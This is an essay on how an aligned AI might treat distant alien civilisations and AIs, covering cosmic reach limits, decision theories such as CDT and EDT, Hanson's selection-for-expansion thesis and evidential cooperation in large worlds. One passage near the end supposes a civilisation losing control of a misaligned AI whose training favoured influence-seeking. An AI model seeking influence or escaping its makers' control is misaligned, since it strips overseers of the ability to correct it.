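# How an aligned AI should treat unknown agents whose values were selected for expansion

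## The question, and the decision theory it needs

An aligned AI acts on humanity's behalf and pursues what humanity would want on reflection. If it managed large resources over long stretches of time, it would also have to decide how to treat alien civilisations and the AIs they build. Humans know nothing definite about these agents, including whether they exist. If they do exist, those that hold most of the universe may hold it because their values favoured expansion, which would make them a skewed sample of intelligent life. The question is whether an aligned AI should help such agents, bargain with them, arm against them, reach the empty galaxies before they do, or ignore them.

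### Out of reach, at a border, in a race

How the AI should treat another agent depends heavily on where that agent is. Some agents may be so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and the AI, so neither can directly affect the other. These agents may still have preferences about what happens in the AI's part of the universe, much as a person can hate cruelty in a country they will never visit. The AI could therefore, in principle, do something they would welcome. Whether it has any reason to do so is a question for ethics and decision theory.

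Once two expanding civilisations meet at a border, each can trade with the other, make agreements, break them or attack. In a race, the two have not met and may never meet, but both can reach the same unclaimed galaxies, and any galaxy one takes is unavailable to the other.

Physics limits which agents we could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth today, even at the speed of light, could reach only galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving now would never reach galaxies beyond that distance. The reachable region, which Ord calls the "affectable universe", contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

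Two civilisations can compete for territory even if neither could ever reach the other's home. One that sets out today from as far as 33 billion light years away, twice the radius of the reachable region, could reach some of the same galaxies we could, and one that set out earlier could come from farther away. Waiting would lose us little of the reachable region, which shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion. A delay of 50 million years would forfeit about 1% of the total. This is Ord's calculation, and it assumes there are no competitors.

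The AI might have little warning before a neighbour arrives. A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to an observer by the time its first light arrives, and a faster one gives even less warning. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could delay all conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it would arrive too late to warn others, who would then discover the civilisation only on contact. The AI might therefore have to choose its policy towards a neighbour before learning anything about it.

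All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown component driving the universe's acceleration, stays constant. In the standard model, it does not thin out as space grows, whereas matter does (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). The assumption of constancy looks less secure than it did when Ord wrote. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) reports that a survey of millions of galaxies conflicts with current predictions, and that some data hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. The final results of another long galaxy survey also fit the leading theory imperfectly, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). According to Ord, only a finite number of galaxies would still be in reach if dark energy varied modestly, but an end to the acceleration would require a new analysis. So the existence of a boundary is more secure than the figure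 of 16.5 billion light years, though neither is certain.

### What alignment leaves open

This question needs separate study even if an aligned AI will do whatever humanity would want, because humanity has no agreed view for the AI to carry out. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people should take into account the values of distant agents who reason as they do, and should ensure that their smarter descendants do the same. Few people have considered the idea, and ordinary conduct gives little guidance. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, yet they donate fairly little to charity and prefer local causes when they do. Moral philosophers also disagree about whether distance matters.

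The words "on reflection" might partly fill the gap, since the AI could help people think the matter through and then act on the result. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* takes roughly this approach. (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal that helping distant, similar reasoners is evidence that they help in return.) Finnveden would leave most such questions to a wiser future humanity and looks for things that people could spoil before then. Actors who believe they are racing to commit first might make foolish commitments. They might also learn too much too early, which is harmful under some decision theories.

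But deferral has a limit, because an AI reflects with whatever decision theory it already has, and that theory may shape where the reflection ends up. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, concludes that if the possible gains from cooperating with distant agents are vast, it becomes more important that AI systems match humans' idealised views on decision theory, and not only their goals.

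An answer must also distinguish two reasons for serving another agent's values. Humanity might care about those values for their own sake, as people care about strangers who will never repay them, or it might expect something in return, such as peace at the border or help for human values elsewhere. Finnveden separates these reasons when discussing trade between AIs and distant civilisations: benefiting those civilisations is good in itself if humans care about what they value, and cooperation may be another reason to benefit them even if humans don't.

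The two reasons can point in opposite directions. Caring about another agent for its own sake depends on what that agent wants, not on how it behaves, and few people would see anything worth promoting in a wish simply to grow as fast as possible. Whether the agent gives something in return depends on its conduct, however good or bad its values are. Decision theory helps an agent get what it wants, whether or not anyone should want it. Oesterheld gives the example of a group of pure sadists playing a cooperation game in which the prize is hours spent torturing a slave. Under good decision theory, each sadist cooperates, and the result is more torture.

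### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The decision theories that matter here recommend different choices in the following game. An AI and a near-copy of it are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects, and each cares only about its own payoff. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| | Near-copy cooperates | Near-copy defects |
|---|---|---|
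| **AI cooperates** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **AI defects** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects and ignores what its choice reveals about others. The AI's choice has no effect on the other room, so the near-copy cooperates with the same probability q whatever the AI does. Cooperating is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so under CDT the AI defects no matter how closely the other player resembles it.

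Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. The near-copy runs almost the same reasoning on almost the same inputs, so the AI's own choice is evidence about the near-copy's. Let p be the chance that the other player chooses as the AI does. Then:

- cooperating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1;
- defecting is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p.

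Under EDT the AI cooperates when 2p − 1 exceeds 2 − 2p, which means when p is above 3/4. At p = 0.9 cooperation is worth 0.8 and defection 0.2, while at p = 0.6 cooperation is worth 0.2 and defection 0.8. Resemblance between the agents is therefore not enough unless their choices are correlated, meaning that choosing one way is evidence that the other agent chooses likewise. The correlation also has to be strong enough to outweigh the 1 that the AI loses by cooperating instead of defecting, whatever the other agent does.

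The figure of 3/4 is specific to these payoffs, and more players can lower it. Oesterheld adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people each choose between taking $5 for themselves (defecting) and giving $2 to each of the other 19 (cooperating). If each of the other players makes the same choice as you with probability p, cooperating pays an average of 38p dollars and defecting pays 5 + 38(1 − p), so cooperating pays more when p is above about 0.57. When there are many similar agents, a weak correlation with each can be enough to favor cooperation.

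Functional decision theory also leads to cooperation, but for a different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would do best wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Against an exact copy, either both cooperate and get +1 each or both defect and get 0 each, so the AI cooperates. Near-copies are harder because the theory has no clear formal account of how much one procedure's output determines the output of a similar one.

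Updateless decision theory departs from EDT once an agent receives new information. Suppose a messenger who predicts both players perfectly tells each of them what the other will do. The AI's choice is then no longer evidence about the other player's, which it already knows. Defecting gets it +2 instead of +1 if the other player will cooperate, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player will defect. Under EDT it therefore defects either way, the near-copy does the same, and both get 0. Oesterheld tells a version of this story with an indiscreet postal worker. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before any message came, which here is to cooperate whatever the messenger reports. A sufficiently similar partner adopts the same policy, and both get +1. The drawback is that such an agent can knowingly accept −1 after hearing that the other player will defect. The example also explains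 why Finnveden worries about learning too much too early, because an agent that follows EDT has evidential influence only over what it does not yet know.

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Their standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box holding a smaller, certain sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. CDT recommends taking both. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of professional philosophers, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards both. Oesterheld finds the case against CDT much stronger than the case for it. Treutlein notes that some variants of CDT also recommend cooperating with an identical program, so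 the labels do not perfectly predict which agents will cooperate.

An AI that started out with CDT would not simply reason its way to the alternatives. Oesterheld imagines an agent that expects to play against copies made from it tonight. Its actions today affect what those copies will be like, so under CDT it should commit now to cooperating with them. This argument does not extend to agents that resemble it for other reasons, because nothing it does now can cause a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy to reason as it does. (Oesterheld allows a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.) Such an AI would cooperate with its future copies but keep defecting against distant strangers, even if its goals were entirely humane, unless those goals included deferring to people about decision theory.

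How much this matters depends on the situation. Oesterheld doubts that real correlations are often as strong as those in the thought experiments, and thinks that people on Earth usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. The same should roughly be true at a border, where the AI can watch how its neighbour behaves. If the AI can never observe the other agents, its own choice may be among the best evidence it has about them.

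### Large worlds and universe-wide values

A "large world" is a universe, or collection of universes, big enough to contain very many agents who cannot reach one another, some of whom reason alike. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that an infinite universe is the reasonable default. A finite one would need either an edge or a shape that closes on itself, and there is no evidence for either. No measurement could prove that the universe is infinite, but the argument for cooperation only requires enough agents that some make decisions similarly to the AI. Ord notes that even a finite universe is probably much larger than the part anyone can observe.

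However many of those agents there are, the AI has a stake in what they do only if humanity has what Finnveden calls universe-wide values. Under such values, a large enough impact beyond the region one can causally affect would dominate the choice between actions. Someone who wants less suffering wherever it occurs may have such values, but an agent that cares only about its own descendants or its own galaxy does not. Oesterheld points out that the other agents must have such values too, since we can't benefit them from here if they don't care what happens here. Many people probably have strong attachments nearby and a weaker concern for everyone else, and an aligned AI would have to find out, among other things, how strong that wider concern would become on reflection.

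## Which values expansion selects for

An agent that an AI meets, races or has reason to take into account probably holds a lot of territory. Some values lead their holders to take more territory than others do, so the AI should consider those values more likely in such an agent. A civilisation that wants as many descendants as possible may hold a million galaxies, while one that regards settling other stars as a kind of pollution will hold one star system. Even if civilisations that stay in their own system were a thousand times more common, those that expand would hold most of the occupied universe.

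The selection thesis generalises this to say that, other things being equal, the agents with the most resources have values that favour expansion more than a randomly chosen agent's values do. This weak form is close to a truism, but people disagree about how strong the selection is. The largest agents might want almost nothing except growth, or they might have nearly the full range of possible aims and share only the habit of expanding.

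### The leading edge of a wave

The case for strong selection goes back to an economic model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), in which colonists spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. Most seeds are lost on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony acts on its own. The wave of colonization spreads for a long time before it meets another.

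Let N be the number of seeds a colony can launch, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. A colony then has N/A successors on average. Suppose N/A is above 1 at the leading edge, so that colonies there multiply while keeping pace with it. Some of them could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, at the expense of having fewer successors. As long as they still averaged at least one, their line would continue and would pull ahead of the others. This process stops only when N/A equals 1, when colonies at the front leave an average of one successor each and put everything else into speed.

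In the same model, such colonists would accept far fewer seeds if each one were tougher. If a seed faces a constant risk of destruction per light year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion plain seeds are therefore worth a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

This derivation doesn't require the first colonists to have wanted speed, because those who wanted something else are not at the front. Hanson adds that colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences will try to catch up rather than stay to build lasting civilisations. He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. But selection favours whatever keeps descendants at the front, and that can include patience. When the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the leading edge wait until their local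 growth begins to slow before they launch. In a steady wave, colonists will wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns keep pace with the wave.

Others have argued that selection works the other way. Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to colonise much. Michael Papagiannis thought that the distances between stars would force every civilisation to give up material growth or perish. Both arguments may be partly right about who survives. But a civilisation that keeps peace among its own members, as it must to survive its weapons, can still be very eager to settle empty galaxies. Restraint can also fail if even one expanding faction leaves, because that faction can start the wave of colonisation. Sagan and Newman accordingly required every state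 and every individual to respect others.

Hanson (2003) stated the conclusion strongly in a mailing-list message, writing that without unified control over the universe nobody can take over evolution in the long run, and that the only natural preferences are those that produce the most progeny. Hanson (2008) was more cautious in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now. That estimate is a reason to plan for strong selection, but not to assume it shaped every powerful agent.

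### One origin or two

Selection can act within a civilisation, when factions or colonies with different values compete for the same empty space, or between civilisations that arose separately. Simple arithmetic shows why these two cases differ so much.

Suppose two factions leave the same planet on the same day, one at 0.98 of the speed of light and the other at 0.99. The faster faction reaches a site ten million light years away about 103,000 years before the slower one. It also arrives first at every other distance, so the slower faction never gets an unclaimed site. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reaches a similar result for resources. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer one can match the poorer one's probes to every target with slightly faster ones, and it takes everything unless the poorer group surprises it.

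Now let the same two travellers start at the same time from separate homes, a distance D apart. They meet almost midway, with the slower one having covered 49.7% of the gap. The slower one also gets first to every point whose distance from its home, divided by 0.98, is less than its distance from the rival's home, divided by 0.99. In static space those points form a ball. With k = 0.99/0.98, the ball's radius is

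kD / (k² − 1) ≈ 49D.

The ball ends near the midpoint on the side facing the rival and extends to 98D on the far side. The faster civilisation has had time to go all the way round only beyond that distance.

The expansion of the universe limits what a faster civilisation can gain, because nobody starting now can get beyond Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years. In an endless static universe, a civilisation that was 1% faster would still end up with nearly everything, leaving the slower one a ball of territory. In ours, that 1% matters a great deal only if the two start close together. If their homes are a billion light years apart, the ball would have a radius of 49 billion light years, too large for the faster civilisation to surround. If they are only 100 million light years apart, the radius is 4.9 billion light years, and the slower civilisation keeps about 3% of what it could have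 reached alone. These figures use today's distances and assume that both civilisations keep up their speed.

A head start can easily outweigh an advantage in speed. Across a distance of 10 billion light years, the slower traveller arrives about 103 million years after the faster one, so it would arrive at the same time if it left that much earlier. Civilisations could well arise hundreds of millions of years apart, in which case those with the most territory may mostly be the ones that arose first.

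### Expanding first and enjoying later

The main argument against strong selection is that expansion helps with almost any aim. An agent that wants happy people, temples or paperclips needs matter and energy, and will have more of both after claiming more galaxies. Such an agent can expand as quickly as a pure expander, which wants only to grow as fast as possible, and pursue its real aims afterwards. If most agents do this, knowing that one of them holds a billion galaxies is very little evidence of what it will do with them.

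A well-known thought experiment compares two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time into otherwise empty space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Both use self-copying probes, which must carry an AI, star charts and a large library of technology. The Eudaimonians' added instruction to build a good society later might increase this information by one part in a billion. Because the information is a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow travel by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then cover 9,999,999,999.99 light years in the time the Locusts cover 10,000,000,000.

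That shortfall is under four light days, and ordinary bad luck, such as a collision or an awkward gap between stars, would have a much larger effect. If the two homes were 10 light years apart, the Locusts would need to travel about 10 trillion light years to get behind the Eudaimonians, some 600 times farther than anyone can go. The one-in-a-trillion figure is a guess, but the outcome would be the same even if it were hundreds of times too low.

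The Eudaimonians may lose little by waiting. Sandberg notes an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, a patient civilisation would postpone most of its consumption even without rivals.

Locusts would get quickly diminishing returns from burning whole galaxies for extra speed, which Eudaimonians would hate to do. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Sandberg shows that their speed, as a fraction of light speed, is then at most √(1 − f²). Making 20% of the mass into probes allows 0.98 of light speed, 14% allows 0.99, and 4.5% allows 0.999. Each step gives up more probe mass for a smaller gain in speed, and at some point dust and radiation make going faster impossible.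 Sandberg concludes that even very fast settlement would consume only a tiny share of the space it reached. He allows exceptions where probes are so likely to fail that a civilisation must send enormous numbers, or where rivals already at the speed limit launch extra probes to improve their odds.

The most impatient racer does not always win either. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can travel at only 0.55 of light speed, so going straight there would take it 361 years. But if the rival first gathers resources from nearby systems, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering.

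Paul Christiano (2019) named the general form of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The term comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use it first. Applied to values, the assumption is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy agents with bad values use to gain influence. If so, good values carry no built-in disadvantage.

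### Where copying fails

A strategy is hardest to copy when the rival using it doesn't mind what it destroys. Suppose two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If both want galaxies to use them, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and ends up with three quarters. If they had split the second galaxy peacefully, each would have had a whole one, so both have reason to make a treaty.

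Now replace one of them with a pure expander that cares only about how much of the second galaxy it takes. It burns its entire half. The other rival does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the new one and leaves it with 0.59 in all. It could copy the pure expander and burn everything, but then it would have only 0.5. The two might still avoid the waste by agreement, except that the pure expander would hold out for at least 71% of the new galaxy, since burning its own costs it nothing it cares about. If it liked burning for its own sake, there might be no agreement to make. (In this model more effort always buys more territory. A speed limit would make the pure expander's advantage smaller.)

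A rival willing to risk ruin for everyone has a similar advantage. Suppose A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first. It can concede, pass the move to B, or make a grab that brings victory with probability 0.6 and ruins both otherwise. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B also passes, each wins with probability 0.5. B would grab, since grabbing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while grabbing is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. So A concedes, and B wins because it considers ruin no worse than losing.

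The argument that agents can expand first and enjoy what they take later looks like a strong reply to the selection thesis when neighbouring agents both want to use what they take. It is weaker where destruction gives an advantage, and where an agent's values forbid some of the steps needed to expand.

### Suffering, scruples, reflection and drift

A civilisation can put off creating happy lives until the race to expand is over, but it can't always put off preventing suffering, because expansion itself may cause suffering. The machinery of expansion may include minds that suffer, an encounter with a rival may lead to war, and an accident or a thief may turn the civilisation's technology to cruel ends. A civilisation that cares about suffering will want to study these dangers before it sets off, and may avoid some targets. One that values happiness but is indifferent to suffering can leave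 at once. The people who care most about suffering today are also often the most doubtful about colonising space. If these views often go together in other civilisations too, selection against the doubt would also remove the concern for suffering.

How much territory a civilisation loses by being cautious depends again on where the rival started. Suppose it spends 10,000 years on these questions and then travels as fast as a rival whose home is 100 million light years away. It loses about one part in 10,000 of its territory. It loses everything to a faction from its own planet that left 10,000 years earlier at the same speed, though it might catch up if technology had improved in the meantime. By Sandberg's formula, waiting is worthwhile when a faster probe shortens the journey by more than the delay, so on a journey of a billion light years, an increase of one hundred-thousandth of light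 speed would make up for the 10,000 years. Concern for suffering thus seems most at risk inside a civilisation whose factions race each other once technology has stopped improving.

Moral constraints can be a handicap, because an agent that refuses to lie, break promises or exploit others can't use strategies that depend on doing so. This matters mostly inside a civilisation or at its border with another, since an empty galaxy has nobody to deceive. A duty to protect fragile biological people is also a handicap, because an enemy can attack those people. Some values may also be easier to talk people out of than others.

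Decent values could also help agents expand. Some people argue that knowledge can grow for a long time only in a tolerant society open to criticism, so dogmatic expanders would fall behind. This argument has force while there is still a lot to discover, but less once everyone has the same mature technology, which is what Hanson assumes.

Wanting to reflect barely slows an agent's expansion if the reflection can happen later. Probes can claim territory and await further instructions while people at home spend a million years deciding what to do with it. Selection works against agents that want to reflect before acting. This matters for an aligned AI because its goals depend on humanity's reflection. It can claim galaxies before deciding how to use them, but it has to decide beforehand whether its way of claiming them is acceptable. A less thoughtful rival might use methods that it would itself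 condemn if it ever considered them.

An agent that tolerates value drift saves effort because it need not check what its successors want. For simple copying, it probably saves very little, because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors far better than living things can. It might save more for colonies that have to learn and adapt. The indirect effect is more important, because a civilisation that tolerates drift keeps producing new variation, and selection can carry its descendants much further towards expansion than the founders wanted.

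### How much selection there is time for

Hanson's model applies only if colonists vary enough, descendants stay similar enough to their ancestors, and colonisation continues for enough generations, and any of these conditions could fail.

If a civilisation locks in its values before its factions begin to race, selection inside it has no variation to act on, and only competition between civilisations remains. Hanson describes an extreme version in which a strong central government keeps all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years. In his account, the critical time begins when competitive colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun colonists who defy it. Once growth slows, colonists far enough away and moving fast enough are beyond its control. A civilisation that wants to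 keep selection from reshaping its values therefore has to act early, when it may not yet know which values it wants to keep, and a badly handled lock-in preserves the aims of whoever was in charge.

The number of generations depends on how far a probe can travel in one trip. Hanson assumed that no probe could reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one trip, while Sandberg considers civilisations that launch probes directly at distant galaxies. To cover 16.5 billion light years, a line of colonists would need more than a billion generations at 10 light years per hop, but about 17 at a billion light years per hop. Fewer generations give selection fewer chances to act, and Sandberg suggests that internal competition might then lead to different strategies from those in Hanson's model. Neither kind of probe exists, and the strength of selection inside a civilisation may depend more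 on this engineering question than on any philosophical one.

The speed of light limits how strongly selection can act between civilisations. If a mildly expansionist civilisation can travel at 0.999 of light speed, one that values only expansion can go only 0.1% faster. Selection would still favour civilisations that expand over those that stay at home, but differences in values would matter little among those that expand. Luck in when and where they originated would probably explain most of the difference in their size.

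Even strong selection at the frontier might leave the interior fairly untouched. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it. Ten years later, he gave the interior a larger role. If colonists at the front occasionally leave behind a few people who are content to stay, those people can develop the system and then resettle the empty ones nearby. Leaving them behind uses so few resources that competition at the front selects against it only weakly. Their preferences are then "arbitrary", in Hanson's word, and determine what happens across the region for a long time.

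Most of the volume of a settled region eventually lies far behind its frontier. So an AI that wants to know what powerful agents are usually like should perhaps consider those that stayed behind rather than those that travelled fastest. Intense competition inside a civilisation would also take resources away from expansion, much as cancer weakens an animal when its cells compete to multiply. The civilisations that hold the most territory may therefore be ones that largely suppressed the internal rivalry that would have turned their members into pure expanders.

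### Selection before the first launch

Some selection happens long before a civilisation expands into space. Its conduct there may depend on quite a small group, the people whose traits would best predict what the civilisation goes on to do. On Earth, this group might be the ten people with the most influence over advanced AI, or the top ten thousand. They would have won a long series of contests, many of them close to winner-takes-all.

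The series of contests starts with chemistry, where life based on carbon and water probably appears earlier and more often than any alternative. The next stages favour planets that stay habitable for billions of years, then the first species on a planet clever enough to shut out later ones. Within that species, regions with better land, energy and transport have an advantage, as do states that encourage science and trade. Companies then compete for the money and computing power needed to build advanced AI, and individuals compete for influence over those companies. If alien societies went through similar contests, the winners would probably be intelligent, ambitious, good at working in large organisations, and rich or close to power.

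Similar pressures may also have given these agents some similar morals. Biologists explain much cooperation by kinship, repeated dealings, reputation, close-knit networks and competition between groups, none of which is unique to humans. Any society that undertakes large projects must deal with members who benefit without contributing, so norms of fairness and punishment may be common. Other filters remove civilisations that destroy themselves, wreck their economies or lose the intelligence they need to continue, though these filters are probably weaker than the contests.

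This suggests that alien values would span a narrower range than values drawn at random from all possible ones. An AI could also study the people who gain control of advanced technology on Earth as an example of what such selection produces. But they are only one example, and the history of one planet can't show which of the winners' traits were necessary and which were accidents. Nobody has estimated how strongly each contest selects for particular values, and two ambitious and cooperative founders can still want quite different things. People persuaded by the argument tend to conclude that, given so much ignorance, we should expect humanity's civilisation and an alien one to produce about equal value. That may be a fair starting point for someone indifferent between them, but it is less convincing for someone who cares about what humans in particular would want on reflection, because humanity's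 descendants would at least begin from human values.

If a civilisation builds a misaligned AI and loses control of it, the AI will have whatever aims its training happened to produce, and these may reflect little of the selection that shaped its makers. Such aims could be closer to a random draw than those of any evolved species. Training might add its own bias if systems that seek influence do better in it. How far the aims stray from the makers' values depends on whether alignment usually fails slightly or completely. A misaligned AI could also copy its goals without error from the start, so later selection at the frontier would have little variation to act on.

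A civilisation that wants resources for some further purpose, however strange, would still expand, because nearly any aim gives it a reason to. If most large civilisations are of this kind, an aligned AI should expect its neighbours to race for resources about as hard as pure expanders do. Unlike pure expanders, these neighbours would have their own reasons to avoid waste.

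## Cooperating with agents one can never meet

Most of the agents that selection has shaped are too far away for an AI from Earth to race, fight or even observe. ECL is the claim that the AI may still have a reason to help them. Oesterheld illustrates it with an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all the suffering within its reach. It can either remove a little more, which is worth 1 unit by its own values, or build a society full of art, science and friendship, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value these things. In some unreachable region, an agent that cares mainly about art has filled its world with it and neglected the wars and suffering animals there, though it could relieve much of that suffering with little effort. If the two agents reason alike, the first agent's decision to build the society gives it evidence that the second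 relieves the suffering.

For this to work, six things have to be true:

1. The world is large enough to hold very many agents.
2. Some of them make choices that correlate with the AI's.
3. Such a correlation is a reason to act.
4. Some of the correlated agents have different values from the AI's.
5. Each side can help the other's values at little cost to its own.
6. Each side cares about what happens where the other is.

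The most doubtful part is a combination of these: whether the AI's choices correlate strongly enough with those of agents who want something else.

### A large world, perhaps too large

Besides infinite space, two other ideas in physics would make the world large. Eternal inflation, a popular theory of the early universe, implies that our universe is one bubble among endlessly many. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world has a vast and growing number of parallel branches. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, point out that only one of the three possibilities needs to be right for the world to be large. They also note that the parallel branches may be less useful than they seem, because the people there who most resemble us probably share our values already, which leaves little to trade.

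Someone unsure about the size of the world can reasonably act as if it is large, because in a large world their choices are evidence about far more agents. Oesterheld mentions an exception for people who want to raise average welfare, because one agent can shift the average more in a small world.

If the world is infinite, an AI can't compare its options by adding up the gains to every agent. Suppose infinitely many correlated agents share the AI's values, and each gains $1 by defecting or $2 by cooperating. Both totals are infinite, so ordinary arithmetic gives the AI no reason to prefer $2. One solution is to compare the totals within a region and see which remains larger as the region grows. Another is to weight each agent so that the sum stays finite. Both rank $2 above $1, but neither is fully satisfactory.

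Defenders of ECL rightly reply that infinite worlds cause trouble for all of ethics, but the problem is worse for ECL. An agent that follows CDT can consider only the finite region its act changes. Under EDT, the act is also evidence about infinitely many other regions, so the agent can't ignore them. ECL therefore depends more than ordinary ethics does on someone finding a good solution.

### Whether minds that differ still correlate

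To show how weak correlations add up, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, and that a billion agents remain. If our cooperation makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. If the correlations are roughly independent of each other, we can be nearly certain of gaining some cooperators, just as someone who draws enough balls can be nearly certain of getting some blue ones even if only one in a thousand is blue. But if there is a 1% chance of correlating with everyone and a 99% chance of correlating with no one, we will most likely gain none.

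Nguyen and colleagues argue that an alien might decide as the AI does because, if there is one right way to reason, good reasoners will tend to find it, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend towards methods that work. They accept that this is contested. Agents can also agree on most things and still decide differently in this case.

The AI's choice is evidence only about agents who share its reasons, however similar other agents are in other ways. Oesterheld imagines someone called Dennis who hopes that everyone will follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The same thinking would lead others to exempt themselves, so Dennis should expect a lot of defection. Similarly, if an AI helps distant agents because of ECL, its choice is no evidence of what agents that reject ECL or have never thought of it will do.

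Some agents might be more likely to defect if the AI cooperates. Oesterheld thinks this is rare, since evolution is unlikely to produce minds that run the same reasoning and then reverse the answer. Nor can every pair of agents in a population be opposed in this way, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

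Under CDT, none of this matters, because nothing the AI does can change whether a distant agent helps.

One of the sharper replies comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who imagines a choice between two bets on the proposition that past events have caused you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. You can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays more whichever way the past went, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if you take Bet 1, the proposition is false and you lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, it is true and you win $1. Some defenders of CDT doubt that this is a genuine decision problem.

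Critics of EDT have an example of their own, which Oesterheld takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. It turns out that a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit, and that gum actually protects people:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chew gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
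| **Don't chew** | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing is sensible, but it seems to be evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it. The usual answer is that the gene presumably works through a craving. Someone who has noticed the craving already has that evidence and learns nothing more about the gene by chewing. Oesterheld adds that similar decision procedures correlate for another reason, because a procedure that outputs "cooperate" does so wherever it runs, without a gene causing the agents' choices.

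This answer is convincing in the gum case, but it should worry supporters of ECL. It works because an act can stop being evidence once the agent knows why it is acting. An AI that understood its own reasons in detail might find that its choice gives it very little evidence about agents whose reasons differ, and perhaps none about any agent that isn't running the same procedure.

Even people who think CDT is probably right might act on ECL, because of an argument called the evidentialist's wager. Suppose doing a favour for distant agents means losing one life here. Under CDT, that loss is the favour's only effect, but under EDT the favour is also evidence that distant agents save 10,000 lives. Someone who gives EDT a 1% chance of being right, and weights the outcome under each theory by that theory's probability, expects to gain about 100 lives for the one lost.

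The wager requires a common scale, so that a life counts the same under both theories. It also works however unlikely EDT is to be right, provided the universe is big enough. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance could then decide the matter, and many people would therefore distrust this way of handling uncertainty. The objection is weaker for someone who gives EDT a sizeable chance, and near-certainty in CDT is hard to justify when philosophers are so divided.

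### What there is to exchange

Oesterheld doubts that good reasoning leads every agent to the same values. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, both think non-causal considerations matter, but they have very different values. If all agents did reach the same values, there would be little need for ECL, since they would already be working for the same things.

Agents with different values can gain from helping each other. The first resources devoted to reducing suffering or preserving a culture usually achieve the most, so many agents could each do a little of this without using much. Agents' circumstances also suit them to different tasks. An AI surrounded by quarrelling civilisations is well placed to promote peace, while one with no neighbours may find it easier to fill space with happy minds. Some aims can also be met together. If one agent values athletic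 achievement and another values friendship, both would welcome minds that win a team sport with their closest friends.

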